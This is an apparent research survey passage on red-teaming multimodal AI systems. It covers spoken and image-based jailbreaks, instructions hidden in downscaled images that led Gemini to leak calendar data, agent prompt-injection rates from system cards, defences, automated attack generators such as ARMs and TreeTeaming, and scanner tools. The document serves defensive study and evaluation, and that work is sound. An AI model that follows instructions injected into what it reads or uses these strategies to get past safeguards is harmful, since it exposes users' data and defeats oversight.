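where each P is the probability of an unsafe answer. If δ is 2 or more, the right-hand side is at least 1, and the bound is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

For persuasive prompts on the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Omni, the researchers estimated a divergence of 0.02, which allows the typed and spoken scores to differ by at most 0.10. The scores were 0.84 typed and 0.75 spoken, which is within that limit. For ReNeLLM, the estimated divergence was 3.33, and the score fell from 0.62 typed to 0.36 spoken. ReNeLLM relies on careful formatting, which reading aloud can't reproduce. The divergences are estimates from a classifier at the model's final layer, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

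InteractiveOmni is the best test of the out-of-range explanation because its representations of speech and text were far apart for all three kinds of jailbreak. If this distance switched off refusals and had no other effect, spoken jailbreaks should have been especially harmful, but persuasive prompts scored 0.83 typed and 0.35 spoken. Refusals don't explain the lower score, since 96% of the model's answers to the spoken versions contained no refusal phrase. The model probably understood the speech less well, so it neither refused nor gave much useful help. Unfamiliar vectors may therefore weaken refusal, but an attacker gains little if they also weaken understanding. A later version that understands speech better could be more dangerous even if its safety training stays the same.

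### Harmful meaning split across channels

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of two cleaning products and types, "How much of each should I put in the bucket?" The photograph and the question are each harmless alone, but together they may amount to a request for instructions on making a poisonous gas. A filter that checks the photograph and the question separately will pass both.

Attackers can create this situation on purpose. One version of FigStep cuts the picture of a forbidden request into pieces so that a detector finds no forbidden text in any single piece. Another attack, described in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* by Erfan Shayegani and colleagues, alters a picture until the encoder gives it nearly the same vector as harmful content, then adds a general, innocent-looking instruction. The harmful subject reaches the model without appearing as a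 word. The attacker needs access only to the encoder, so this attack is one of the better arguments that vectors can get around safety training on text.

One of the audio attacks that Chen and colleagues tested also splits its meaning between inputs. The recording contains a sensitive word in fragments, and typed text tells the model how to reassemble it. The attack averaged 0.62, which is high but below the 0.71 to 0.87 of ordinary typed jailbreaks. An attacker who can type would therefore do better with an ordinary jailbreak, unless a filter blocks it. Splitting is meant to get past such a filter, but the experiment didn't include one, so it doesn't show how much splitting helps in that case.

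Developers test combinations of text and images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September, describes tests that used disallowed requests combining the two and measured how often the answers were safe. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. These tests use requests that the model should refuse. To find out whether the model has become too cautious about combinations, testers also need harmless pairs that look similar, such as the same two bottles with the question "Which shelf do these go on?"

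### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the victim in a prompt injection. The usual explanation for prompt injection is that the model receives everything as one sequence of vectors, with no reliable mark separating what the user wants from what the model is only supposed to read. This applies equally to text and pictures, but pictures and sound add ways to hide the injected instruction from people.

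In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated pictures whose hidden instructions became readable only after software shrank them. Many systems shrink a picture before the encoder processes it, so the model read text that the user never saw. The attack worked on several Google products, including a command-line version of Gemini, which sent the user's calendar data to the attackers. A tester who inspects only the original upload would miss the instruction, so a test record should include the picture as the encoder received it.

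An attacker can put an instruction in an image or recording without using readable words. In 2023 work that Kapoor and colleagues summarize, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues used gradients to blend instructions into pictures and recordings. When a user asked an ordinary question about the file, the model followed the attacker's instruction. The experiment used open research models and needed access to their weights. If a system transcribes speech first, it is easier for an attacker to say the instruction aloud where the microphone will pick it up.

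Developers now publish injection results for agents that browse the web or operate a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that injection never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. This suggests that agents are more vulnerable to injection through screens than through code, but the agent's tasks and permissions also differed between the two settings and may explain part of the difference.

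| Model | What the agent did | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operated a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operated a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operated a screen | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsed the web in 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coded, used tools or operated a computer | 15 | 8.5% |

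The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for that model, and the one for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The improvement within 2026 is very large, so judging current agents by the February results would be misleading.

Finding no vulnerable cases in 129 scenarios does not prove that there are none. Even if 2.3% of the situations an agent meets were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would have a 5% chance of including none of them. The test scenarios are also not a random sample, because real attackers look for the cases that testers left out. The Decoder also reports a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

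The results for Opus 4.6 also show that extrapolating from a single-attempt success rate can be misleading. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would be practically certain to succeed within 200 attempts. The actual success rate was 78.6%, so attacks seem to have failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. With Anthropic's safeguards, the rate was 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have used only 14 scenarios, in which case the safeguards protected three more of them.

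GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% attack success rate, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public competitions. In OpenAI's own automated tests of instructions hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. Either of Astra's figures alone could mislead readers about the agent's safety, because the tests use different attacks and the 8.5% allows the attacker 15 tries, while the 99.79% counts single attacks. Both tests include injections that arrive as plain text, so neither measures how well the model resists an instruction that appears only in a picture.

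### What the defences gain and cost

Input filters are meant to stop an attack before it affects the model. For its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a multimodal monitor that checks all the text and images going in and then the finished picture. Because the monitor can consider text and images together, it may catch meaning split between them that separate filters would miss.

In late 2025 Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that adapted its methods over 100 attempts in each environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The original safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. A buyer can therefore conclude very little from the fact that a system has a safeguard. The improved safeguards also reduced the risk by more than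 choosing Opus over Sonnet did. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company regards even a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

A filter also blocks some harmless requests and takes time and computing power. Developers seldom publish measurements of these drawbacks for pictures or sound, but a test of text requests about biology gives some idea of the trade-off. SecureBio, an outside organization, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also turned away 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, although this change reflects the model as well as its filters.

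For speech, a developer can go back to the cascade and filter the transcript. This removes attacks that depend on how the sound itself affects the language model, but Chen and colleagues point out that it also discards tone of voice and adds a delay. It also leaves text jailbreaks unaffected. When the transcript is accurate, the divergence in Chen and colleagues' bound is zero, so a request that works when typed works just as well when spoken.

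Safety training on several modalities is meant to make the model itself refuse. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's resistance to injection partly to training against an automated attacker (one of the attack generators described in the next section). The evidence that such training helps is good for injection overall but weaker for images, where two model families got worse in Ford and colleagues' comparison of generations. Chen and colleagues offer some hope for speech, because they found that plain harmful requests had similar representations when typed and spoken, and the models refused both. This suggests that refusals learned from text can carry over to speech, as jailbreaks do. Fixing a jailbreak in text may therefore partly fix it in speech, but developers have to test speech to know.

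Other defences limit what the agent may do once an attack gets through. An instruction in a photograph can't make the warehouse assistant pay a supplier if the assistant has no access to payments. Microsoft has developed a stricter version called FIDES, which according to PYMNTS uses information-flow control to prevent injection "deterministically". Such a system tracks which data came from untrusted sources and applies fixed rules to what that data may influence. The rules don't depend on recognizing an attack, so they can work the same way for a picture, a recording or a web page. But they protect only against the actions they cover. If the assistant's job is to recommend accepting or rejecting a delivery based on a photograph, no rule can stop the photograph from influencing the recommendation.

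Asking the user to confirm important actions is a milder limit. OpenAI tested its confirmation policy in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The test covered the agents' own mistakes and included no injected instructions, so it gives only a rough idea of how well the policy protects against an attacker. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced harmful or unauthorized outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, harmful or unauthorized outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks barely changed, going from 4.3% to 4.5%. A better model leaves less for the policy to prevent, but the user still has to answer the questions. People who confirm dozens of harmless actions may also stop reading the requests.

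### Channels that few people test

Most research uses still images. Of 65 experimental works surveyed in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 58 used images or video, 9 used audio and 4 specifically targeted video. The survey excluded papers that were not peer-reviewed, so it probably misses recent work on audio, but that alone cannot explain such a large imbalance.

Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 map classifies attacks by the modality the attacker changes and the modality the attack affects. For attacks that optimize an input, it has no entries for altered video that affects sound or still images, or for altered text or sound that affects video. It does include an attack on a video question-answering system, in which changing a few important frames led to wrong answers.

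Even the better-studied channels have gaps. Ford and colleagues used still images and single messages, so their results don't cover a picture that becomes harmful only after several turns of conversation. Chen and colleagues tested synthetic speech with different voices and speaking speeds, but they didn't play jailbreaks across a noisy room. Real microphones could weaken an attack or hide it better. Languages other than English need separate tests with pictures and sound, because the ranking of models changed in Spanish.

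Combinations of three or more channels get the least attention. The experiments by Ford and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues pair text with either pictures or sound, so they would miss a fault that appears only when a photograph, a voice note and a typed comment each supply part of an instruction. The warehouse assistant accepts all three in every inspection, so its testers would have to build test cases that combine them.

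Most systems process only a sample of a video's frames, so even for a simple attack, a tester should find out which frames the system keeps before placing an instruction in the video. If the instruction is in a skipped frame, the model never receives it, and the failed attack is not evidence that the system is safe.

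## Automating the search for multimodal failures

Experienced red teamers wrote the 363 scenarios that Ford and colleagues used, but a company that retrains its model every week can't commission a new set each time. Automated red teaming uses software to write and refine test cases in a loop. A generator proposes a test case, such as a picture with a typed question, and the target, the system under test, answers it. A judge scores the answer, and the generator uses the score to improve its next proposal. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the limit on attempts is reached.

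Most of these loops need only the target's answers, not access to its weights. They can also search more freely than the gradient methods described earlier, because a language-model generator can switch to an unrelated idea.

### One cycle in the warehouse

Suppose the testers want to know whether a supplier could get a crushed carton accepted. They give the generator this goal and the limits from the threat model. A supplier controls the packaging but can't type a comment, so the generator may change how the carton looks but not the comment. The generator describes a carton with a crushed corner and official-looking wording on the side, and an image model draws it. The assistant recommends sending the goods back because of the crushed corner.

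The testers specified the damage, so the judge can treat "accept" as a wrong answer. It gives the attack one point out of five and records that the assistant mentioned the corner but ignored the wording. The generator keeps the damage and revises the wording. The assistant then recommends repacking, which is a milder mistake than accepting the carton, and the judge gives three points. If a later version gets the carton accepted, the program saves the picture, the answer and the steps that produced them.

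The image model may have left out the damage, in which case the assistant was right to accept the carton and the attack failed. The software therefore has to check the picture as well as the answer. Someone should also print the label and photograph a real carton, because a generated picture that fools the assistant may not work through a warehouse camera.

### What the systems search over

The narrowest kind of search improves one test case at a time. *TRUST-VLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to choose a harmful activity, describe a picture of it and break the request into two innocent-sounding hints. Two judge models then read the target model's answer. If neither found it harmful, a classifier identified the type of answer, such as a refusal or general safety advice, and the language model that wrote the test case received a fixed suggestion for that type. The activity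 and the basic form of the attack stayed the same. Against LLaVA-1.5, the success rate reached about 90% within ten refinements for most kinds of harm and then levelled off.

*IDEATOR* (2024) uses a generator that can process images. After each failed attempt, the generator reviews its last picture and the target's reply, writes down what went wrong, and composes new text and a new picture. With seven separate starts per goal and up to three rounds per start, it got harmful answers from MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, on 94 of 100 goals. MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it had complied with 35 of the goals when asked directly.

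The same experiment compared fresh starts with refinement. Seven starts without refinement succeeded on 85% of the goals. Three starts with three rounds each succeeded on 80%, even though that allowed nine queries instead of seven. Against this model, trying a new idea was generally more effective than refining an old one.

*IDEATOR* then collects successful attacks into a fixed test, VLJailbreakBench, with 3,654 image-and-text samples on 12 topics. Every model gets the same samples, unlike in an adaptive search, which tailors its attacks to each target. The benchmark still isn't neutral, because its harder part was built from attacks on GPT-4o mini, which had the highest attack success rate of the eleven models tested, at 72.2%. The rate was 46.3% for GPT-4o and 19.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

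A wider search combines different attacks. In *ARMS*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built ARMs, an agent with 17 attacks as tools, such as placing a request inside a fake email thread or a flowchart. The agent applies one attack, looks at the result and can add another on top. To test whether the agent does more than pick the best tool, the researchers ran every attack on every request and kept the highest score. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this brute-force method reached 84.0%, while the agent reached 95.2%.

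ARMs keeps a memory of the most harmful result for each pairing of harm category and attack type. The chance that it ignores this memory and explores on the i-th request is

εᵢ = 0.1 + 0.9 e^−(i−1)

This is 100% for the first request, 43% for the second and about 14% for the fourth. From then on, the agent mostly builds on what has already worked. The memory has separate slots for different attack types, which is meant to stop one successful trick from crowding out the rest.

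*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues at Meta, 2026) searches over conversations. Its generator takes a written policy instead of a particular harmful request and writes an opening message that might lead to a violation. It then continues the conversation for up to three turns, choosing a text or image attack each time, and can also invent its own attacks. The generator also learns from earlier openings. Showing it only successful ones, instead of a random mix, raised its success rate against Llama 4 Maverick from 21.7% to 33.0%.

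The widest of these searches looks for new strategies. In *TreeTeaming*, Li, Li and Shao (2026) had a language model grow a tree whose branches are broad approaches, such as impersonating an authority, and whose leaves are specific strategies. In each round the program either improves a leaf or adds a new one. A leaf qualifies for improvement if its success rate is above

τ = max{0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1}

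where N is the number of strategies tried so far, up to a maximum of 15. With six strategies in the tree, the threshold is 24%. The program would then refine a strategy that worked 30% of the time, but if none did better than 20%, it would look for a new idea. Each strategy gets at most two improvements, so a single good one can't use up the whole budget. When the researchers replaced the tree with a plain list, success on GPT-4o fell from 87.6% to 71.8%, and the strategies became more alike.

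### One model, very different scores

| System | Targets | Budget | Attack success rate | How the researchers judged diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST-VLM | Four open models and GPT-4o | Up to 50 refinements per test case | 95% on LLaVA-1.5; 82% on GPT-4o | Word overlap between prompts; similarity of pictures |
| IDEATOR | MiniGPT-4, with the same attacks reused on three other open models | Up to 21 queries per goal | 94% on MiniGPT-4; 75–88% on the others | Examples of the pictures and strategies |
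| ARMs | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4; GPT-4o; four sizes of InternVL3 | 30 steps per request | 74–96% on Claude Sonnet 4, depending on the test set | Similarity of test cases |
| FERRET | Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o | 3 turns per conversation | 21.7%, 15.3% and 18.7% | Similarity of text and pictures combined |
| TreeTeaming | Ten open models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 strategies; up to 5 refinements per sample | 87.6% on GPT-4o; 61.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet; 76.4% on Qwen3-VL-235B | Word overlap; similarity of pictures; distance between strategies |

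Attack success rates against GPT-4o range from 18.7% for FERRET to 94.0% for ARMs on one set of requests. Mehrabi and colleagues calculated FERRET's rate over every conversation, while most of the other papers counted a goal as achieved if any attempt within the budget worked, so the gap doesn't show that FERRET is five times worse at finding faults. An attack that succeeds 18.7% of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent tries 87% of the time, which is almost exactly TreeTeaming's rate. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows how much of the difference the counting rule could explain.

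"Attack success rate" can also change meaning within a paper. Chen, Liu and colleagues use it to mean the average harm score of the answers on three of their six test sets, and the share of answers that received the top score on the other three. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that a red-teaming result should estimate a clearly defined quantity under a probabilistic threat model. That means stating which goals and attacks the rate averages over, and how much weight each gets.

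Most of the scores in the table are for models that are now outdated. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024, and LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 are older still. The newest models tested in the five papers, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-VL, came out in 2025.

### Results on newer models

The methods still worked on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) broke published attacks down into 30 small strategies. For each request, their software combines three strategies for the text and three for the picture. Within ten queries, it succeeded on 97.7% of 350 harmful requests against each of the two models. They also ran IDEATOR with GPT-4.1 as the generator, and it succeeded on 64.6% of the requests against GPT-5.

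The images may have contributed little to the result on GPT-5. On 50 requests about illegal activities, the text strategies alone succeeded 94% of the time, the image strategies alone 24%, and both together 100%. The image-only test was harsh because the typed part still contained the original harmful request, which a filter could easily catch. But a score of nearly 100% from a "multimodal" method doesn't by itself show that the model handles images poorly. In the older *IDEATOR* experiment, images alone succeeded 85% of the time and text alone 86%.

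*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 37 known attacks against 20 models. The average success rate was 13.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22.9% for GPT-5.2 and 33.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025. An average like this is a poor guide to the worst case. One attack succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5% of the time and another 90.5%, so a tester who had tried only the first would have thought the model extremely safe.

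For models released in 2026, the evidence comes mainly from text attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of jailbreak. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The best family, which searches a tree of rewritten text prompts, succeeded on 8.8% of requests against Claude Fable 5.1, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. These rates are far below those on older models, though the strict judging probably accounts for some of the difference. The models were also much weaker in some areas than these overall rates suggest. For example, Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of the requests about psychological manipulation. It remains uncertain how well a search that uses images would work against these models.

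### How far the claim from Oulu holds

Lempinen and colleagues wrote that multimodal systems lack automated ways of finding risks. All five systems were public before that paper appeared in April 2026, and each can generate attacks across two modalities, run them and judge the outcome without a person writing every test. The claim is therefore wrong if it means that no such methods exist, but more convincing if it means that their coverage is limited.

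All five send still images with text, and none sends sound or video. For the warehouse assistant, they cover the photo, the comment and the two together, or 3 of the 15 channel combinations counted earlier. Ready-made attack collections cover even less. Wang and colleagues compared their collection with nine others and classed eight of those as text-only. Sound may be fairly easy to add, since a speech generator can read automatically written jailbreaks aloud, but an attack split between a voice note and a photograph would need a generator that coordinates the two.

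The five systems also search almost exclusively for harmful content. TreeTeaming starts from the goal of making the model produce unsafe content, and TRUST-VLM covers six kinds, such as hate and self-harm. ARMs is more flexible because a tester can give it any written definition of a risk. Chen, Liu and colleagues used the EU's AI Act and rules from an American financial regulator, but the agent still succeeds by getting the target to write something it shouldn't. A supplier who wants a crushed carton accepted needs an answer that is wrong but looks inoffensive. The warehouse's testers would have to replace both the goal and the judge to search for such answers.

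The threat model would need to change too. In these experiments, the attacker controls both the picture and the typed text, like a user trying to jailbreak a chatbot. A supplier controls only the picture. In a prompt injection, the victim types the text without knowing about the attack. A search that relies on clever wording in the typed text would therefore overstate what either attacker could do.

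Automation for theft and hijacking exists, mostly in newer work on agents. *AutoPI* (2026) presents an automated red teamer for prompt injection, and *SIR* (2026) presents a self-improving one for agents that operate computers. *RedPhys* (2026) describes a platform for testing models and agents that deal with the physical world. All three appeared after the Oulu paper, so Lempinen and colleagues had a stronger case on this point when they wrote than they would now.

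It is harder to say whether the searches find anything new. The ByteDance method can only recombine published attacks. ARMs started with 17 attacks. The researchers describe 11 of them as new, but people designed those 11 before the search began. TreeTeaming has the best evidence of discovery. Starting from a single example, it repeatedly arrived at strategies that distract the model with something irrelevant. Li and colleagues then added an eye-catching, harmless object to the images used in FigStep, the older attack that writes requests in images. FigStep's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 87.5%.

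That result should worry anyone who relies on a fixed list of attacks, because a model that almost completely resisted the original FigStep failed against a slight variation. But TreeTeaming can make only the pictures that its 11 image tools allow, such as rotated, overlaid or newly generated ones. It can't calculate an invisible change to the pixels, so it would miss a fault that only such a change can trigger, however many strategies it tried.

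### Why success is not coverage

Suppose the warehouse assistant has 20 separate faults. One search finds a label that always works and reuses it on a thousand cartons, so its success rate is 100% but it has found only one fault. Another search succeeds 30% of the time but finds 12 faults. The second search is far more useful to the company, which could fix 12 faults instead of one.

A generator rewarded for success drifts towards reusing a few tricks that work, which researchers call mode collapse. *AutoPI* gives examples from prompt injection. In PIMiner, two of the seven strategies supplied about 80% of the examples that the generator learned from. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, settled on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. OpenAI requires its attacker not to collapse into one style, and Google DeepMind rewards its attacker for using different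 techniques rather than new wordings.

The experiments on images show the same trade-off between success rate and diversity. When Chen, Li and colleagues gave their generator one example to imitate instead of eight, its success rate rose from 95% to 97%, but the diversity of its prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.71. In Mehrabi and colleagues' comparison, an older method called FLIRT produced the most diverse attacks but had the lowest success rate on all three targets.

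*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found a larger gap in a different kind of test, where AI models tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs but took similar routes and never reused a stolen password on another service. GPT-4o mini succeeded in only 56%, yet took 98 different paths in 100 runs. GPT-4o mini would therefore be more useful to a tester who wanted a list of weaknesses, although Flash-Lite would give a more reliable demonstration.

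Treating the attack success rate as a measure of coverage can also make a defence look better than it is. In *AutoPI*'s tests, PI-Guard reduced the success rate the most but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities. MELON removed 18.8%. No defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked, so attackers would fail more often at first but still have every method available.

Chen, Liu and colleagues found something similar after training InternVL3-38B, an open model, on attacks that ARMs had discovered. The success rate of SI-Attack, which shuffles pieces of the picture and text, fell from 67.7% to zero on one test set, so a developer who tested only with SI-Attack would have concluded that the problem was solved. The success rate of ARMs fell from 98.5% to 69.6%.

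### What a measure of coverage would need

Most of the papers measure diversity instead. They turn each test case into a vector zᵢ, usually with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and calculate

D = 1 − average of cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs of test cases

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so D is zero if all the test cases are identical and grows as they become less alike. ARMs scored 0.423, compared with 0.294 for SI-Attack, the next most diverse method in that experiment.

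This number measures the variety of the attacks, not of the target's faults. CLIP responds strongly to what a picture shows, so one trick applied to a carton, a barrel and a sack would look diverse even if all three pictures exposed the same fault, while two different tricks applied to the same carton would look alike. Mehrabi and colleagues also calculated diversity over all their conversations, including those where the attack failed, so a generator could score well with many different attacks that don't work. Scores from separate papers aren't comparable either. FigStep's diversity is 0.205 in *ARMS* and 0.075 in *TreeTeaming*, which measured only FigStep's pictures.

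Li and colleagues come closer by comparing strategies instead of test cases. With GPT-4o as the target, 15 strategies from TreeTeaming were slightly further apart on average than a set drawn from 15 published methods (0.275 against 0.263). But these are distances between CLIP vectors of each strategy's name and prompt, so describing similar ideas differently could raise the score.

Measuring coverage requires some account of what there was to find. *AutoPI* divides prompt injection into the units of a taxonomy and reports the share of units in which at least one attack succeeded. The warehouse's testers could make a grid of channels, attackers' goals and types of damage, and record the number of attempts and successes in each cell. Recording attempts would distinguish an untested cell from one in which 500 attempts failed. Those failures would be some evidence of safety, but only against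 the kinds of attack the generator can make. The results also wouldn't cover faults that nobody thought to include in the grid.

Other researchers have derived the categories from the failures themselves. In the *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), several tools searched for warnings that a car's AI assistant failed to pass on from the manual. The organizers pooled all the failures, used software to group similar ones into clusters, and measured how many clusters each tool had reached. This method doesn't need a predefined taxonomy, but it measures each tool only against the others. A fault that every tool missed isn't included in the total.

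*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports several measures, including distinct confirmed faults per hour, the share of threat categories reached, how often a fault recurs in repeated trials, and how much it differs from known attacks. Experts also check a sample for false alarms, since a judge's mistakes would otherwise count as discoveries.

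None of these figures estimates how many faults remain. Testers could get a rough answer by planting known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. They could also borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two independent searches each produce a list of distinct faults, and the overlap indicates how many exist. If the first finds n₁, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

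N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one search finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists, the estimate is 30 faults in total. The searches have found 18 together, so about 12 remain. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the searches don't influence each other. Two generators built from similar language models, with similar image tools, would tend to find the same faults, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If neither generator can send a voice note, the estimate also leaves out every fault that needs one.

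## Choosing a scanner and checking its verdicts

A scanner is a packaged red-teaming program with its own attacks and judges. Researchers built the search systems in the previous section mainly for experiments, so a company that wants to test an assistant every week will probably start with a maintained scanner. The company must check that the scanner can send the kinds of input in the company's threat model, and then that its verdicts are right. The second check is easy to skip because the scanner prints a precise percentage even when its judge is inaccurate.

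### What the open tools can test

Comparisons of free tools usually include some of the seven below. NVIDIA develops garak, Microsoft developed PyRIT and the older Counterfit, and Meta publishes Purple Llama. Giskard comes from a company of the same name. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) began at IBM, and AVISE is the tool from Oulu.

| Tool | What it can send | Documented tests of training data or successive updates | How it judges |
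|---|---|---|---|
| garak 0.18.0 | Text; images with text; audio with text | None | Mostly fixed rules, some models |
| PyRIT | Text, images, audio, video, files | None | True/false, graded, category or custom scorers |
| Giskard | Text | None | Fixed checks and language models |
| Purple Llama | Text, and some images with text | None | Code analysis and language models |
| ART | Text, images, audio, video, tables | Poisoned training data, but not successive updates | Compares the model's output with the right answer or the attacker's target |
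| Counterfit | Text, images, tables | None | Checks whether the output changed as the attacker wanted |
| AVISE 0.2.7 | Text | None, though continual learning is a stated aim | Fixed rules, a language model, or both |

A tool may include a test that a normal scan never runs. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the release page for version 0.18.0, advertises more than 190 probes (garak's name for its attacks), including modules for images and audio. By default, a scan runs every active probe and skips the inactive ones. Garak's reference pages list both versions of its image probe, which uses the FigStep attack, as inactive, and its audio probe is inactive too. Someone could therefore run a standard scan on the warehouse assistant and get a long report without sending the assistant a FigStep image or a recording.

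PyRIT is more like a toolkit. Microsoft lists converters that turn text into speech or pictures, alter existing images and recordings, or make a video from a still image, and a tester can chain several together. Microsoft's *Multi-Modal Targets* shows how to send a picture and a typed question in one message. The tester has to assemble most of this, and Lempinen and colleagues say that PyRIT requires a lot of skill in writing prompts.

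ART is the only one of the seven with documented attacks on training data. It was designed for models such as image classifiers and speech recognisers, and Lempinen and colleagues rate its coverage of language as limited. It also relies on researchers to add their own new attacks, which few people find easy. Purple Llama focuses on insecure code and harmful content, although its CyberSecEval 3 tests from 2024 include instructions hidden in images. Giskard tailors its attacks to a description of the application but offers little control over individual test cases.

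The warehouse's testers would therefore need at least PyRIT for the photos, voice notes and comments, and ART for a poisoned batch of confirmed cases. None of the seven tools has a ready-made test for tracking a model through a series of updates. The testers could run a scanner every Monday and compare the reports, but they would first have to know how much scores can vary between runs on an unchanged model.

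### Published comparisons that are out of date

OWASP's guide to testing tools lists PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo, another open scanner, as able to test only text. The guide is still online, with a note that its assessments were accurate as of September 2024. Its entries for these three tools, out of the five it reviews for generative AI, are now wrong. Promptfoo's *Audio Jailbreaking* describes a test that reads prompts aloud, and PyRIT and garak have the image and audio features described above.

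The PyRIT entry may have been wrong from the start. Microsoft was already describing PyRIT as a tool for multimodal models in October 2024, and OWASP's table lists speech recognition tasks for PyRIT a few lines after marking audio as unsupported.

ART can test for poisoned data, but a reader could easily conclude otherwise because OWASP ticks "development time model poisoning" for it and leaves "training data poisoning" blank. Lempinen and colleagues cite a 2024 master's thesis from their own university about reproducing ART's data poisoning attacks.

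The Oulu paper's comparison is also out of date. It describes garak as relying heavily on fixed sets of attacks, but NVIDIA now describes a mixture of static, dynamic and adaptive probes. A buyer should check a tool's release notes and list of active tests before trusting any comparison table, including the one above.

### The AVISE experiment

Lempinen and colleagues demonstrated AVISE on nine open language models with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters. A few of the models can process images, but the researchers sent them only text and did not update any weights during the test, so the experiment did not test multimodal input or continual learning.

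Yifan Jiang and colleagues devised the Red Queen attack, in which the user pretends to want to prevent a crime and gradually draws out instructions for committing it. In one case, the user poses as a teacher worried that some students are making a fake passport. Lempinen and colleagues hand-picked 25 of the original 560 conversations, covering six illegal activities.

In a scripted conversation, the attacker's second message is written for a certain reply to the first, so if the model answers differently, the rest of the script makes little sense. The researchers therefore added a small language model that rewrites every message after the first to fit what the target has just written. They ran all 25 conversations on each model with and without this rewriting, which gave 225 cases each way. The same small model was used separately as a judge, and it flagged a case if the target's answer contained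 potentially harmful instructions. The researchers then read every case themselves.

The table compares the judge's count with the researchers' count. Each figure is out of 25.

| Model | Judge, with helper | Researchers, with helper | Judge, no helper | Researchers, no helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
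| Ministral 3 14B | 21 | 21 | 9 | 7 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 10 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 17 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 10 | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Total (of 225) | 113 | 108 | 60 | 19 |

(The paper's summary of results gives 8 for Qwen 3 without the helper, but its case-by-case list has 9, which also matches the total of 60.)

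With the helper, the failure rates reported by the judge ranged from 8% for Qwen 3.5 to 84% for Ministral 3. By the researchers' own counts, the helper raised the number of real failures from 19 to 108. A tester who used only the fixed script would have thought that four of these models resisted the attack completely.

The judge's figures alone would have hidden part of that effect. For Qwen 3.5 and both Nemotron models, the judge flagged fewer cases with the helper than without it, which would suggest that the helper weakened the attack, but the researchers counted more cases with the helper for all three.

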